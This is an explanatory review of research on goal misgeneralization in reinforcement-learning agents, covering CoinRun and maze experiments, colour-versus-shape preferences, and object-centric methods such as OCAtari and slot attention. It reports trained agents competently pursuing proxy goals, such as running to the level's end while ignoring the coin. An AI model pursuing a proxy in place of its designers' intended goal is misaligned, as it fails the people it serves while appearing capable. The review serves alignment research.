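# Do object-centric and relational priors reduce goal misgeneralization in reinforcement-learning agents?

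## What goal misgeneralization is, and how coin and maze tasks show it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained machine-learning system keeps its skills when its environment changes but applies them to the wrong goal. Researchers have studied it mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The best-known example is a video-game character that learns to collect a coin in levels where the coin always lies at the far end. If the designers then move the coin, the character still dodges the monsters but runs past the coin to the far wall.

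The reward in that example had no flaw, since the agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin. But an agent that ran to the end got the same reward as one that went to the coin. One possible remedy is to give the agent an object-centric representation, which replaces its pixel input with a set of separate objects and their attributes, and a relational prior, which makes it compute with relations between those objects, such as distance. This might make the agent more likely to learn "reach the coin" than "run right", or it might not. Experiments with agents that see only pixels suggest what such a prior would have to change.

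### Agents, rewards and goals

An agent, in reinforcement learning, is a program that acts in an environment step by step. At each step it receives an observation, which in most of the experiments below is the image on the screen, and picks an action, such as a move to the left. Its policy is the rule that connects the two: for every observation, a probability for each action. The environment answers with a reward, a number that the designers' reward function assigns to what has just happened. Training adjusts the policy, usually a neural network, so that the average sum of rewards over an episode goes up. (Later rewards usually count for slightly less than earlier ones. The sum with this discount is the return.)

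Many of the games researchers use generate their levels by program, so levels are plentiful. The training distribution is the range of situations an agent can encounter in training and how often each kind occurs. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it encounters later.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) identifies goals from behaviour rather than from the network's internals. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well. The paper does not claim that the network represents the goal or desires it. The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to pursue, such as reaching the coin. A proxy goal is a different goal that earned the same reward in training, such as reaching the end of the level. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, after a distribution shift, the agent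 stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, in which an agent performs competently on unfamiliar inputs but towards the wrong objective.

### The coin at the end of the level

Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced the platform game CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The level ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps, and only the coin gives a reward.

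In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used this game to test what goal an agent had learned. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, and a convolutional network without memory. In every training level, the coin lay at the right end, next to a wall. In the test levels, they placed it at a random spot that the character could reach. Without further training, the agent competently reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. The conference version of the paper reports that the behaviour in each experiment was consistent across ten training runs with different random seeds.

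An agent that reaches the end of the level could have learned at least two proxy goals, moving right or going to the tall wall at the far right. Langosco and colleagues separated these by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through, so "move right" describes the policy better than "go to the wall". Their networks also had a second output, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and is used in training to improve the policy. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimate. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies, and neither was the coin.

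An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it by accident. To account for this, Langosco and colleagues used the rate at which an agent would collect an invisible coin as a baseline. Even agents that had only seen coins at the end of the level missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline implies, which suggests that they were not completely indifferent to it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the earlier *CoinRun* training with the same numbers of levels and steps. Their standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels with randomly placed coins. A crude policy that only moves or jumps to the right, choosing at random among such moves, collected it in 55.50%, so an agent can collect the coin in more than half the levels without pursuing it. The gap of 3.63 percentage points could come from an interest in the coin, but it could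 equally come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive, which the crude policy lacks. Armstrong and colleagues favour the second explanation. They also saw the agent jump against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind the agent. The earlier paper used a different baseline, so the two papers' rates are not directly comparable.

### Cheese, gems and keys

The same paper by Langosco and colleagues contains three maze experiments, each with a different kind of proxy. In the first, a mouse was trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was in a random place in the test mazes, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. This closely resembles CoinRun because both agents pursued a position instead of a visible object, although finding a corner of a maze takes more than moving in one direction.

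The second maze rules out position as an explanation, because the training reward, a yellow diagonal line, appeared at a random spot. The agent could recognise it by its shape or its colour. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between colour and shape. It went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding trials in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow objects. The training reward fits both goals equally well.

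In the third task, keys and chests, the agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest, and only opening a chest brings a reward. Training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test mazes held twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it had no use for half of them. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory, shown in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues measured much lower reward in the mazes with many keys than in training.

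Keys and chests differs from the other tasks because picking up a key never earned a reward by itself in training, whereas the coin was always at the end of the level. The agent needed keys to open the chests that gave the reward, and it picked up keys more often than it opened chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest this as one reason why an agent may learn to pursue keys.

### Why the reward does not break the tie

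In a CoinRun level with the coin beside the right-hand wall, a policy that heads for the coin and one that heads for the wall make the same moves, pass through the same states and collect the same reward. Training updates the network only from what happens in such episodes, so more levels of this kind, or more time spent on them, provide no evidence for one policy over the other.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put this formally. Let V(π, θ) be the expected return of a policy π in a level θ under the intended goal, and Ṽ(π, θ) its expected return under the proxy goal. The level is non-distinguishing if

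argmax Ṽ(π, θ) ⊆ argmax V(π, θ), with both maxima taken over all policies π.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal, and distinguishing otherwise. The definition deliberately doesn't require the converse, that every policy best for the intended goal is also best for the proxy, because what matters is whether pursuing the proxy ever lowers the agent's reward in training.

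Goal misgeneralization differs from the problem of a badly written reward function. An agent that exploits a flawed reward scores well on it while doing something the designers dislike, whereas in goal misgeneralization the reward function is right and the agent scores poorly on it after the shift.

When several policies earn the same reward in training, something other than the reward must determine which one the agent learns. Shah and colleagues name two candidates, which are random effects, such as the network's initial parameter values, and the model's inductive biases. An inductive bias, or prior, is anything besides the training data that makes a learner favour some solutions over others. A convolutional network trained on pixels has such biases too, whether or not anyone chose them with goals in mind. Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization.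 Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that survive a shift, and some proxy must match the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. They stress that these conditions are not sufficient, because the agent may still happen to learn the intended goal. They expect agents to favour proxies that are easier to learn, either because they rely on simpler features or because they give more frequent feedback. They therefore mention a different inductive bias, along with more varied training, as possible ways to get the intended behaviour.

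### How much variation it takes

More varied training is the remedy with the most direct evidence. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in 0 to 20% of levels, then tested them all on levels with randomly placed coins. They counted how often an agent missed the coin and went on to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced these failures, and higher percentages reduced them further.

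Shah and colleagues replicated the CoinRun result with a different training algorithm and a network that has memory, so the failure does not depend on the first paper's algorithm or network. They averaged over ten seeds and tested each on 1,000 episodes. The agent trained on the usual levels, with the coin at the very end, obtained nearly identical rewards whether the coin was visible or invisible. This is clearer evidence that the agent is indifferent to the coin than the original experiment provided, because the same trained agent plays both versions and only the coin's visibility differs.

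They also widened the stretch in which the coin could appear during training, instead of occasionally scattering it over the whole level. An agent trained with coins spread uniformly over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. It had never seen a coin in the first four fifths, so it had evidently learned more than a slightly larger target area. A plausible explanation is that running to the wall fails in some levels when the coin is even slightly displaced, which makes going to the coin the obvious alternative.

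The first maze required more variation in training than CoinRun did. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the upper right corner and enlarged that region step by step. Performance on fully random mazes rose as the region grew, but to the researchers' surprise, the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The CoinRun figures, 2% of levels or a fifth of the width, therefore should not be assumed to hold for other tasks.

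A theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues helps explain why a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. Training usually stops within some margin ε of the best attainable return. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α in training. When α is no larger than ε, that policy counts as good enough, even though it may fail in nearly every level after the shift. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing and the margin is 2%, training may well produce a policy that pursues the proxy. The theorem shows only that this can happen, not how often, because it doesn't model the learner's biases.

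Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that in a small grid maze with cheese usually in one corner, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels produced goal misgeneralization until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. A version of keys and chests needed about the same share, while a third maze, where the proxy was a dish on which the cheese usually lay, needed only 1%. They also tried training methods that search for levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. These methods replay the informative levels more often, and all of them succeeded in the corner maze with 1% of distinguishing levels. Most of them need some distinguishing levels in the training distribution. When there were none, the search could help only if it could create some by editing existing levels.

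Designers who know that the coin may move can move it during training. A prior would be most useful when designers have not considered that possibility or cannot produce the right levels, because they must then rely on whatever else pushes the agent towards one goal or the other.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

In CoinRun, an agent that dies at the first monster scores zero. An agent also scores zero if it clears every obstacle, runs past the coin and stands at the wall until time runs out, as in the videos on the web page that accompanies *Goal Misgeneralization*. These failures have little in common, and fixing one may not fix the other. A low score after a distribution shift can have at least three causes.

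An agent that fails in a new environment may be competently pursuing the wrong goal, which is goal misgeneralization, or it may have lost competence because a shortcut has vanished. A shortcut is a feature that indicated the right action in training but need not do so elsewhere. Some shortcuts become goals, as the right-hand end of the level did in the coin task. Others only indicate the next action, and without them the agent has no basis for choosing one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a similar distinction, describing goal misgeneralization in terms of shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. An agent that has memorised the route from a fixed start to a fixed goal has a shortcut policy in this sense, and it wanders when it starts somewhere else in the same maze.

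The remaining possibility is general incompetence, where the agent cannot pursue any goal sensibly. The simplest case is an agent with too little training, which fails on the training levels too. A shift can have a similar effect on a skilled agent if it spoils the whole input. Langosco and colleagues give the example in their conference slides of a CoinRun agent that sees images with altered contrast. Shah and colleagues flipped the observations of an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, and it got stuck near the edge of the map.

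Langosco and colleagues tried to make the difference measurable. They ask whether a path through the environment is better explained by an agent heading for some goal or by a device reacting to what is in front of it by a fixed rule. Their definition of goal misgeneralization requires a low reward on the test levels and a path that is better explained by an agent heading for a goal. They checked this on a 20-by-20 grid with four kinds of scripted path. Smaller numbers in the two middle columns mean a better explanation.

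| Path | −log probability if an agent | −log probability if a device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training place, path leads there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, path wanders unless it meets the memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

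The method picks out the lost walker, but it classes both the path to the old place and the path to the new one as goal-directed. Only the reward distinguishes these two paths, so the definition needs to include both goal-directedness and reward. The scripted paths are an easy case. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, where it is also hard to decide which goals to consider.

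In practice, experimenters use simpler signs to distinguish goal misgeneralization from a failure of capability. One sign is how an episode ends. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted a death or a character stuck halfway as a capability failure, and a missed coin followed by arrival at the end as goal misgeneralization. Experimenters can also score the agent on the proxy goal. The misgeneralizing mice of Abdel Sadek and colleagues earned high returns on ordinary levels and high proxy returns on the distinguishing levels, which an incompetent agent could hardly do. To check whether an agent failed because the change removed a feature it relied on, or because it is generally incompetent, experimenters can restore that feature and leave the rest of the change in place. If the skill returns, the agent relied on the feature. The boundary is not sharp, since a large enough change removes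 many useful features at once.

A very low score can be a sign of competence. Shah and colleagues took the sphere-visiting agent from another research team, which had trained it alongside a partner that visited the spheres in the right order. The agent had learned to follow that partner. When Shah and colleagues swapped in a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed it too and received a large negative reward. Doing nothing, or acting at random, would usually have earned 0 or 1.

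A better score after a shift is therefore ambiguous in tests of object-centric and relational priors. The structured input may have led the agent to pursue the coin instead of the end of the level, or it may have helped the agent survive without changing its goal. In CoinRun, an agent that survives more often also collects a few more coins by accident.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more strictly than Langosco and colleagues. They count a failure only if the agent could also have achieved the intended goal in the new environment, which they provisionally test by asking whether a little further tuning would get it to do so. If a CoinRun agent had never learned to turn back for a coin to its left, and would need long training to learn it, its skilful run to the wall would be goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition but a failure of capability under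 Shah and colleagues'.

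## Which feature an agent trained on pixels takes as its goal

In Langosco and colleagues' maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. Networks trained on pixels might favour colour in general, or the result might depend on details of that maze. Two later papers report experiments with hundreds of agents in small mazes, but their conclusions about colour and shape differ. None of these agents had object structure in its input, so the results are a baseline for the priors discussed later.

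### The same training with different seeds

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) begins with a weakness in the original test. The game draws each image at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made the red line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. An agent that cannot see the line has little choice but to go to the gem, so the original result is weaker evidence for a colour preference than it seemed.

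They therefore built a simpler maze. It was always 5 by 5 squares and had no dead ends, so an agent could reach either object without crossing the other. They also redrew the objects in pure colours. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the training levels. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 unseen levels, where two other objects replaced the yellow line, and recorded which object it reached first and how long it took. A trained agent takes 4 steps on average and a random one takes 96, so short episodes indicate that an agent has kept its skill. Because an agent heading for one object steps on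 the other by accident about 20% of the time, the researchers counted reaching the same object first in 80% of levels as a full preference.

When the choice was between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original maze, and several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still went to the gem, and most remained competent. The same training procedure had produced capable agents with opposite preferences that differed only in their seed.

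Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how the image encodes colour. The network receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. In the green channel, a green line looks identical to the yellow line from training, whereas the gem has the wrong shape. In the red channel, the yellow gem is bright and the green line is not. An agent that appears to prefer shape over colour may therefore just be relying on the green channel instead of the red one.

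The maze backgrounds had textures whose colours were unevenly spread over the three colour channels, which might be why red and green lines gave such different results. With black backgrounds and 100 new agents, the two results became much more similar. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. An agent that relies on the green channel should choose the green line. It should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line, because a red line on black is invisible in the green channel. The two preferences were correlated across the agents, with one accounting for 56% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.56).

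That leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents with a red line on a black background, where the line is visible only in the red channel. They expected no misgeneralization, since the agents had only one channel to rely on. But when given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly, and the researchers say they do not know why.

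To look for rare outcomes, they also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. An experiment with ten seeds, more than many papers use, would almost certainly miss such an agent.

### Scores for coloured shapes

Brown and Young studied a wider range of goals. Their mazes have 8 by 8 cells, and each cell is a wall with probability 0.2. The agent receives an image of 128 by 128 pixels. The goal is an object with one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring), so there are 12 possible goals. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for every other step, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps.

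They trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, each copy on one of the eight red or black objects as its second goal. The 96 copies and the 12 original agents made 108 for the main analysis. Blue was not used as a second goal because red and blue each occupy one channel, so it would only have repeated the results for red. Another 190 agents trained in mazes with a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward, which brought the total to 298.

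For the tests, Brown and Young added green objects and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which form 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, and they counted how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

They summarised these choices with Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rank players. Each object has a score V for a given agent, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

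P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Reaching neither object counts as a competitor with a score of zero, so the agent usually does not reach an object with a negative score.

Such scores describe an agent well only if its choices are consistent. If it preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, no set of scores could fit. To test for consistency, Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This accuracy is somewhat surprising, because nothing in training required the agents to rank objects they had never encountered. It also suggests that an agent's goal is often a matter of degree. Dorn, Alex and Krueger, in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit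 Goal Conditioning*, similarly found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, although the choice between them was often inexplicable.

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a single feature, such as redness, by averaging its scores over all objects with that feature. Shapes generally influenced the agents' choices more than colours did. The cross was the most salient feature, meaning that agents learned to rely on it more readily than on others that fitted equally well. Black was the least salient. The maze walls were also black, so colour did little to distinguish a black goal from its surroundings, and agents with black goals generalised by shape instead.

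Shape did not always have the advantage. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Earlier training also affected which features the agent preferred. An agent that trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses kept a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds, although neither feature earned any reward in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the old preference could also block a new one. When an agent had already learned to pursue red objects of another shape, further training on red crosses strengthened its preference for red, but it came to value the cross shape much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start. This is probably because going to anything red already earns most of the reward in the second stage,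 so the agent has little incentive to learn about the shape. In some of these cases, the agent's reward did not drop when the goal changed.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, simulates how training would change ten latent variables rather than the network's 4.8 million parameters. These variables represent what the agent values.

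The method describes each object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 otherwise. With the latent variables written as w, the value of an object is

v = φ · Sw.

Here S is a ten-by-ten saliency matrix, which determines how fast the agent comes to value each feature. It also allows for confusion between features, where training on one makes the agent value another more or less. The preference function turns values into choices. If a maze contains objects a and b, the predicted probability that the agent reaches a is

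P(a) = exp(v_a) / (exp(v_a) + exp(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

The next step is to simulate training. Let p be the predicted probability that the agent reaches its training goal. The method starts from the same initial value for all ten latent variables and changes them in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases

J = p + τh(p), with h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

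The first term favours reaching the goal. The second is largest when p is one half, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and τ sets the strength of this effect. If there is a second training stage, it starts from the latent variables that the first one produced, so an early goal can affect later ones.

Finally, the method adjusts S, τ and the initial value to reduce the difference between its predicted choices and the real ones. Together these are 57 numbers, and all 298 agents share the same values.

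The equations also offer a simple explanation of blocking. In a maze without distractors, the latent variables stop changing when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, which is about 1.43 for the fitted τ of 0.698. This value is split among the goal's features. If learning starts from zero, a simplifying assumption, the fitted matrix implies that training on red crosses gives the cross shape a value of about 0.97 and red about 0.47. If the agent trains on red diamonds first, red already has a value of 0.80 when the crosses appear, so less value remains to be learned and the cross shape ends up with only 0.36.

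Brown and Young compared the method with simpler or altered versions of it and with a baseline that gives every outcome the same probability. The table shows the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, a measure of prediction error that is 0 for a perfect prediction.

| Method | Error on held-out training histories | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only to one-stage agents |
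|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Order of the stages ignored | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Pairs of features added, no confusion between features | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| No confusion between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Only the last stage counts | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The version that considers only the last stage does much worse than the full method, so an agent's earlier goals matter. Their order matters less, since ignoring it barely increases the error on held-out histories. When fitted to all the data, the full method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of the pairs that were not near-ties, compared with 77.28% for the last-stage version. The full method's figure fell to 79.03% when the researchers ignored the probability of reaching neither object.

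The main limitation is that Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed and used the same network design, training algorithm and type of maze for all of them. They argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for the lack of repeated seeds. This is plausible for averages over many agents but not for individual cases. The agent that preferred red objects to diamonds might have done the opposite with another seed, given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. However, the saliency matrix, which draws on all 298 agents, does support a preference for red over diamonds, with derived feature strengths of 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond.

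### Why colour mattered more in one maze and shape in the other

These strengths suggest that the choice of objects explains part of the disagreement. A cross is nearly twice as strong a feature as red, but a diamond is weaker than red. If Brown and Young had used only red and blue diamonds, they would probably have concluded that colour matters more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared only one pair of shapes, a line and a gem, so we can't tell from their results how other shapes would have done.

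The colours differed as well. A yellow line is visible in both the red and green channels, so agents could learn to find it in more than one way, and a red or green line matches it in only one of those channels. Red and blue, the two bright colours that Brown and Young used for goals, have no channel in common. The other paper's closest experiment to theirs used a red line on a black background, and the agents split about evenly rather than favouring colour. This comparison is imperfect too, because the yellow line in the test had the right shape and also matched the training goal in the red channel.

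Image resolution may explain Langosco and colleagues' original result. Their largest mazes had 25 by 25 squares, so each square was two or three pixels wide in the agent's image, and a line or a gem was at most a few coloured pixels, with hardly any shape to learn from. Resolution is unlikely to explain the difference between the two later papers, where squares were about 13 and 16 pixels wide, respectively.

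The two groups also used different convolutional networks and measured preferences differently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mostly relied on a few direct choices between two objects, whereas Brown and Young averaged over every object with a given feature. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

### How the encoding affects salience

Brown and Young attribute the advantage of shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks and cite two papers on image classification in support. In one of these, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network had to match a picture of an object to one of two others, one with the same shape and one with the same colour. It chose the one with the same shape in 68% of cases.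 But the strength of this bias varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed, even though they classified images almost equally well.

The other paper supports the claim less than the citation suggests. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, trained small networks on objects whose names depended only on their shape. Before training, their convolutional network matched objects by shape in 38% of cases, by colour in 42% and by texture in 20%. It acquired a clear shape bias from as few as six examples of each of eight categories. When the names depended on colour instead, the networks acquired a colour bias from less data. In these experiments, the preference for shape came mostly from the labels.

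Other results count against a fixed preference for shape. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested networks on images with reversed brightness, which keep the shapes but change the colours. Networks with similar accuracy on normal images performed very differently on these, so the researchers concluded that convolutional networks have no intrinsic shape bias. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained classifiers on images in which several cues predicted the label equally well, and found a strong preference for colour.

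*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general account. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it from the input. In its experiments, when two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred the more available feature even when it was less predictive. Linear networks showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more of it. In images, features of larger objects tend to be more available.

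These were classifiers rather than agents, but the problem is similar. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, the features that identify them are equally predictive, and availability can determine which goal the agent learns. Availability is close to what Brown and Young call salience. The seed and earlier training also matter, but availability is the influence that designers can most directly change through the input. For example, black goals were hard to identify by colour because the walls were black, and the background textures affected whether agents preferred a green line to a yellow gem.

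Feinman and Lake stored texture in a separate fourth channel because even an untrained network favoured shape when they drew texture over the colours in the usual three. In another experiment, they replaced the images with three lists of 20 binary numbers per object, one each for shape, colour and texture. An untrained network then matched objects by shape in 35% of cases, by colour in 33% and by texture in 32%. Listing the attributes separately had removed almost all of the initial preference, and the attribute the network later relied on depended on the labels.

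## How object-centric and relational priors are built into an agent

An object-centric representation does for a whole scene what Feinman and Lake did for single objects, listing the attributes of each one separately.

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. An agent trained on pixels usually receives the last four frames in greyscale, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers. An object-based agent can play from 12 numbers, the x and y positions of the ball and both paddles in the last two frames. Such an agent has to find the objects in the frame, describe them by attributes, relate them to each other and choose an action. In all the designs below, the agent learns how to act, but the designs differ in how much of the first three steps a person fixes in advance.

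### Finding the objects

The 12 numbers come from software that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) present in *OCAtari*. It runs Atari games and supplies a list of objects with every frame. Each object has a category, position, width, height and colour, and some have other properties, such as the direction a skier faces.

The software can find objects by searching the frame for known colours or by reading the console's memory, which holds only 128 bytes. In Pong, the opponent's paddle and the scores are the same orange, so the colour search also uses the fact that the paddle never leaves the area between the white boundary lines. To learn what each byte of memory means, the researchers let agents play, correlated the bytes with the positions from the colour search, and changed single bytes to see what moved on the screen. Reading the memory is about 50 times faster than searching by colour,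 and it keeps track of objects that blink or disappear behind others.

This step involves no training. The designers even decide what counts as an object. Delfosse and colleagues define an object as a small element that the agent can interact with, so the walls in Pong and the maze in *Ms. Pac-Man* are background. An agent can learn Pong's boundaries by playing, but the researchers warn that it may struggle with a maze it cannot see. By the same definition, the tall wall at the end of a CoinRun level would be background. That would remove "go to the wall", one of the proxies Langosco and colleagues tested, but would leave "move right", which described their agent better.

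A robot with a camera has no game memory from which to read the objects around it. One alternative is a supervised detector, a network that learns to find objects from images labelled by people or a graphics program. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, trained one on computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple solids, with labels for position, shape, material, colour and size. The objects in an image have no natural order, so the training procedure matches each prediction to a label before computing the error. The network learns how to recognise the objects, but the labels determine which properties it predicts, so it would not predict material if nobody had labelled it.

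### Slot attention

Locatello and colleagues introduced slot attention, which divides the content of an image among a fixed number of vectors, called slots, each meant to hold one object. The method also works without labels.

A convolutional network first turns the image into N feature vectors, one for each position on a grid. The K slots start as random vectors from a shared distribution. Learned linear maps give every position i a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and every slot j a query qⱼ. The match between a position and a slot is Mᵢⱼ = kᵢ · qⱼ / √D, where D is the length of these vectors. The share of position i that goes to slot j is

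aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ), with the sum taken over all K slots.

The shares of each position add up to 1 across the slots, so one slot can gain a larger share only if others lose some. The slots therefore compete for pixels, or more exactly for positions on the grid. In ordinary attention, the weights add up to 1 over the inputs, so several slots could describe the same object without reducing one another's weights.

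Each slot then takes a weighted mean of the values it has won,

uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ vᵢ / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ,

and a gated recurrent unit, a small network that controls how much of an old vector to keep, merges this mean with the slot's previous content. The same unit updates all the slots. Locatello and colleagues repeated the whole step three times per image.

The training signal comes from rebuilding the image. A decoder turns every slot j into a picture x̂ⱼ and a mask mⱼ, which indicates the pixels that the slot accounts for. At each pixel the masks add up to 1. The loss is the mean squared error over all P pixels,

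L = (1/P) Σₚ ‖xₚ − Σⱼ mⱼₚ x̂ⱼₚ‖²,

where xₚ is the true colour of pixel p. Nothing in this formula mentions objects or reward. Separate objects emerge because a slot has limited room, and pixels that belong together are presumably easier to describe together.

In scenes of up to six solid objects, the masks scored 98.8% for matching the true outlines, where 0 is a random grouping and 100% a perfect one. Turning these scenes grey barely lowered the score. Scores were lower for flat shapes, at 91.3% in colour and 69.4% on a set with only white shapes on black. The designer chooses the number of slots, which was seven for scenes of up to six objects, and surplus slots stay empty. Locatello and colleagues expected the method to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures.

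Slot attention has since become a mainstream approach, according to *QASA* (2026), a paper on a newer variant. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes several extensions, including SAVi, which adapts the method to video by predicting how the image moves, and DINOSAUR, which reconstructs the features of a pretrained image network instead of the pixels. But Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* that existing slot methods are still too sensitive to low-level features and have a limited grasp of contours and shapes. This matters for goals because the salience problem of pixel-trained agents could recur when the image is divided into slots, before the policy receives them. A coin that resembles its background might never get its own slot, which would leave the policy without a separate representation of the coin to pursue.

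Unlike an entry in OCAtari's lists, a slot is a vector of unnamed numbers, and training determines which of them, if any, encode colour or position. Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020), in *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations*, use an object finder that falls between the two. Its designers split each object's vector into parts for appearance, location and depth, and training determines how each part encodes its property. This split makes it possible to include a goal such as "this object, in that place" in the agent's input.

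### Relations written by hand

Once the agent has objects with coordinates, the simplest relational prior is a formula. A designer who thinks that distance matters can compute

d(a, b) = √((xₐ − x_b)² + (yₐ − y_b)²)

for every pair of objects and add the results to the input. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses readable concepts of this sort and keeps them separate from the choice of action, for which its authors extract decision trees.

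*An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) presents a framework based on hand-written relations. It adapts the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an environment, which consists of states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another. In the object-oriented version, the designer specifies classes of objects, the attributes of each class and the relations that can hold between classes. The state is the list of all the objects' attribute values.

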